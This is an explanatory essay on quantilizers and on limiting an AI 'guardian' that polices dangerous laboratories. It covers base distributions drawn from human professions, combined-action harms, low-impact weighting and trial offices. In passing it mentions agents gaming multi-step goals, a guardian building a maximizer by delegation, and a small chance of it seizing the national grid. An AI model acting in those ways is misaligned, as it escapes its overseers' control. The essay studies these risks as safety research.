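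Limiting an agent's capabilities is an alternative to both reckless optimization and constant refusal. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a goal will cause a catastrophe unless the goal's description is astronomically long, but an agent with suitably limited capabilities can use an imperfect goal to improve on the present state of affairs. Designers would still have to find the right limit for a guardian. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind predicts that quantilizers would perform significantly worse because they restrict all of an agent's planning equally, and doesn't expect them to be worth that loss.

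### Dividing the role into familiar tasks

Designers could use each profession only for work it has done. The guardian might search for hidden laboratories as intelligence analysts do, close them as regulators do, and contain outbreaks as the smallpox workers did. This is probably the best use of the real records, because designers would know something about the harm each profession does in its own task, and the professions together would cover much more of the guardian's work than regulators alone.

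Combining tasks can still cause new harm. Suppose the records show that closing a city's airport harms nobody because food comes by road, and that closing its roads harms nobody because food comes by air. A guardian that closes both starves the city, even though the hidden harm of each closure is zero on record. Adding up the bounds for the separate decisions doesn't help, because the total is also zero.

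The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Analysts intercept telephone calls, regulators close businesses, peacekeepers surround a district, and health workers search homes. Each action is ordinary for the people who do it. A guardian that did all four in one city for a year would be running something close to a military occupation.

A coordinator also has to decide which task comes next. If the guardian gives each warning to whichever part is predicted to score highest, the intelligence part may be chosen every time, as the officers were in the mixture. The coordinator therefore needs its own base distribution. People who run national emergency centres might supply one, though the agencies they coordinate can object. For example, a regulator who receives a tip from spies can ask for better evidence before she closes anything. Designers could preserve some of this independence by letting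 the parts share only the information that separate agencies would share, and by letting each part reject a request.

An agent assembles a factored plan from separately chosen parts. Taylor's bound covers such a plan only if the total harm is the sum of the parts' harms, or if the designers know which parts interact and treat those as a single choice. For the city, the guardian would rank pairs of decisions about the airport and the roads, keep the top fraction q of the pairs, and pick one at random. It could still act step by step, closing the airport first and then choosing what to do about the roads from the kept pairs that start with that closure. If people close both once in 10,000 crises, a guardian with q = 0.01 would close both at most once in 100, whereas a guardian that made the two choices separately could close both every time.

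This requires data on pairs of decisions, such as how often officials close the roads when the airport is already shut. Separate records of aviation regulators and traffic police don't contain that. Real plans also seldom divide into independent parts, so the designers would have to guess which interactions they could ignore.

Human approval of each step could catch some of the interactions they missed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites evidence that developers can stop language-model agents from gaming their goals over several steps by training them to look only one step ahead and rewarding steps that an overseer approves of. It also warns that a naive version might leave agents unable to plan for the long term. A guardian could manage without long-term plans in some emergencies but would need them to prepare for a pandemic.

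Delegation is an ordinary step that poses a particular problem. Officials hire contractors and order software all the time, so these actions would be common in the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other agents as quantilizers. A guardian that copied a regulator's decision to order a better search program might build a maximizer and hand the search to it.

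### Weighting actions by low impact

Another proposal builds the base distribution without using human behaviour. The designers give the agent a list of other goals it might have had, such as making paperclips or curing malaria, and estimate how much each action would change its ability to achieve them. Actions that change this ability very little get high weights in the distribution, and actions that change it a lot, such as seizing a power station, get low ones.

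Suppose telephoning a laboratory has an impact of one unit, closing it has an impact of five, and taking over the national electricity grid has an impact of 20. If each extra unit halves an action's weight and these are the only options, the call gets a probability of about 94%, the closure about 6%, and the takeover about one in 560,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks the takeover first and the closure second would take over the grid about once in 5,600 warnings and otherwise close the laboratory. The designers would get this good result without studying any officials or importing the vices of spies or the passivity of peacekeepers.

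But they would lose the main reason for trusting a quantilizer. Nobody has acted according to this distribution, so they couldn't use it to estimate k. It also contains none of the unwritten rules people follow, such as checking that a building is empty before locking it. If it includes every possible action rather than three sensible ones, most of it will be meaningless movements and garbled messages, so useful actions will be extremely rare and q will have to be tiny.

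The measure can also miss serious harm. Killing an elderly stranger might hardly change an agent's ability to make paperclips. The CIA's vaccination ruse gave the agency little new power, so it might also have looked low-impact, but many parents stopped vaccinating their children afterwards. Conversely, some ways of measuring impact would penalize the guardian for preventing a pandemic.

A low-impact weight might work better as a correction to human behaviour. The designers would multiply each action's probability in the human record by a weight between zero and one, and then rescale the results. If the average weight is one half, the rescaling can at most double the probability of any action, so Taylor's bound at most doubles. In the original laboratory example, officials order the air strike once in 1,000 warnings. If the strike's weight is one in 1,000 and q = 0.01, the guardian would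 order it once in 5,000 warnings instead of once in ten. The correction would lower coverage wherever the effective actions have a high impact, but it would keep the knowledge in human behaviour and the evidence about its average harm.

### A trial office

If no record of the job exists, designers could try to create one. Governments might appoint people to a limited version of the guardian's office, with authority over, say, laboratories in countries that volunteer. Reviewers could overrule these appointees, and independent investigators would track the effects of their decisions, including effects on people outside the laboratories.

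*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) comes closest to describing how a machine could learn from such an office. It introduced the imitator that asks for help when its credible models of a person disagree. The imitator learns while the person is still in the job and gradually takes over. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts after each attempt. The paper drops that assumption, which is important for a guardian because it can't restart the world after a mistake. It proves that if an event would be unlikely with the human in charge throughout, its probability also stays limited when the imitator takes over.

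Their example is a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client leaves for good if the recommendations clearly stop matching his tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million possible descriptions of how the agent chooses. In 20 simulated runs, it asked the agent for help an average of 487 times out of roughly 12,000 requests per run, and no client left. However, the clients' tastes never changed and one of the half-million descriptions was exactly right, and neither condition would hold in an office that deals with new kinds of emergency.

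A trial office would provide evidence that exercises can't. Officeholders would face real laboratories and complaints, and investigators could count the people who lost their jobs or missed medical treatment because of a closure. Designers would learn how often officeholders choose common measures, how they react when reviewers overrule them, and whether they start asking for more power after a few years.

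Designers would learn little about rare disasters even from a large trial. Twenty officeholders who each handle five warnings a week would make about 26,000 decisions in five years. If none of those decisions caused a disaster that kills ten million people, the lowest bound the designers could claim with 95% confidence at q = 0.01 would still be about 115,000 deaths per decision.

The reviewers also make the record harder to use. If the designers copy only the decisions the reviewers allowed, they lose the boldest proposals, and coverage may be too low. If they copy every proposal, they include the ones the reviewers stopped, and nobody knows how much harm those would have done. A trial without reviewers would avoid this problem but would itself be dangerous.

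More data wouldn't solve the problem Cohen and colleagues described in their 2024 paper on imitation in unprecedented situations, because appointing an AI to the full office would still be new.

Governments could expand the office in stages, adding countries and powers only after the record at the previous stage looked good. This would limit the damage from an early failure, but each new stage would begin without a record of its own. Officeholders who had closed laboratories sensibly in 30 cooperative countries might never have dealt with a nuclear-armed country that refused to let them in.
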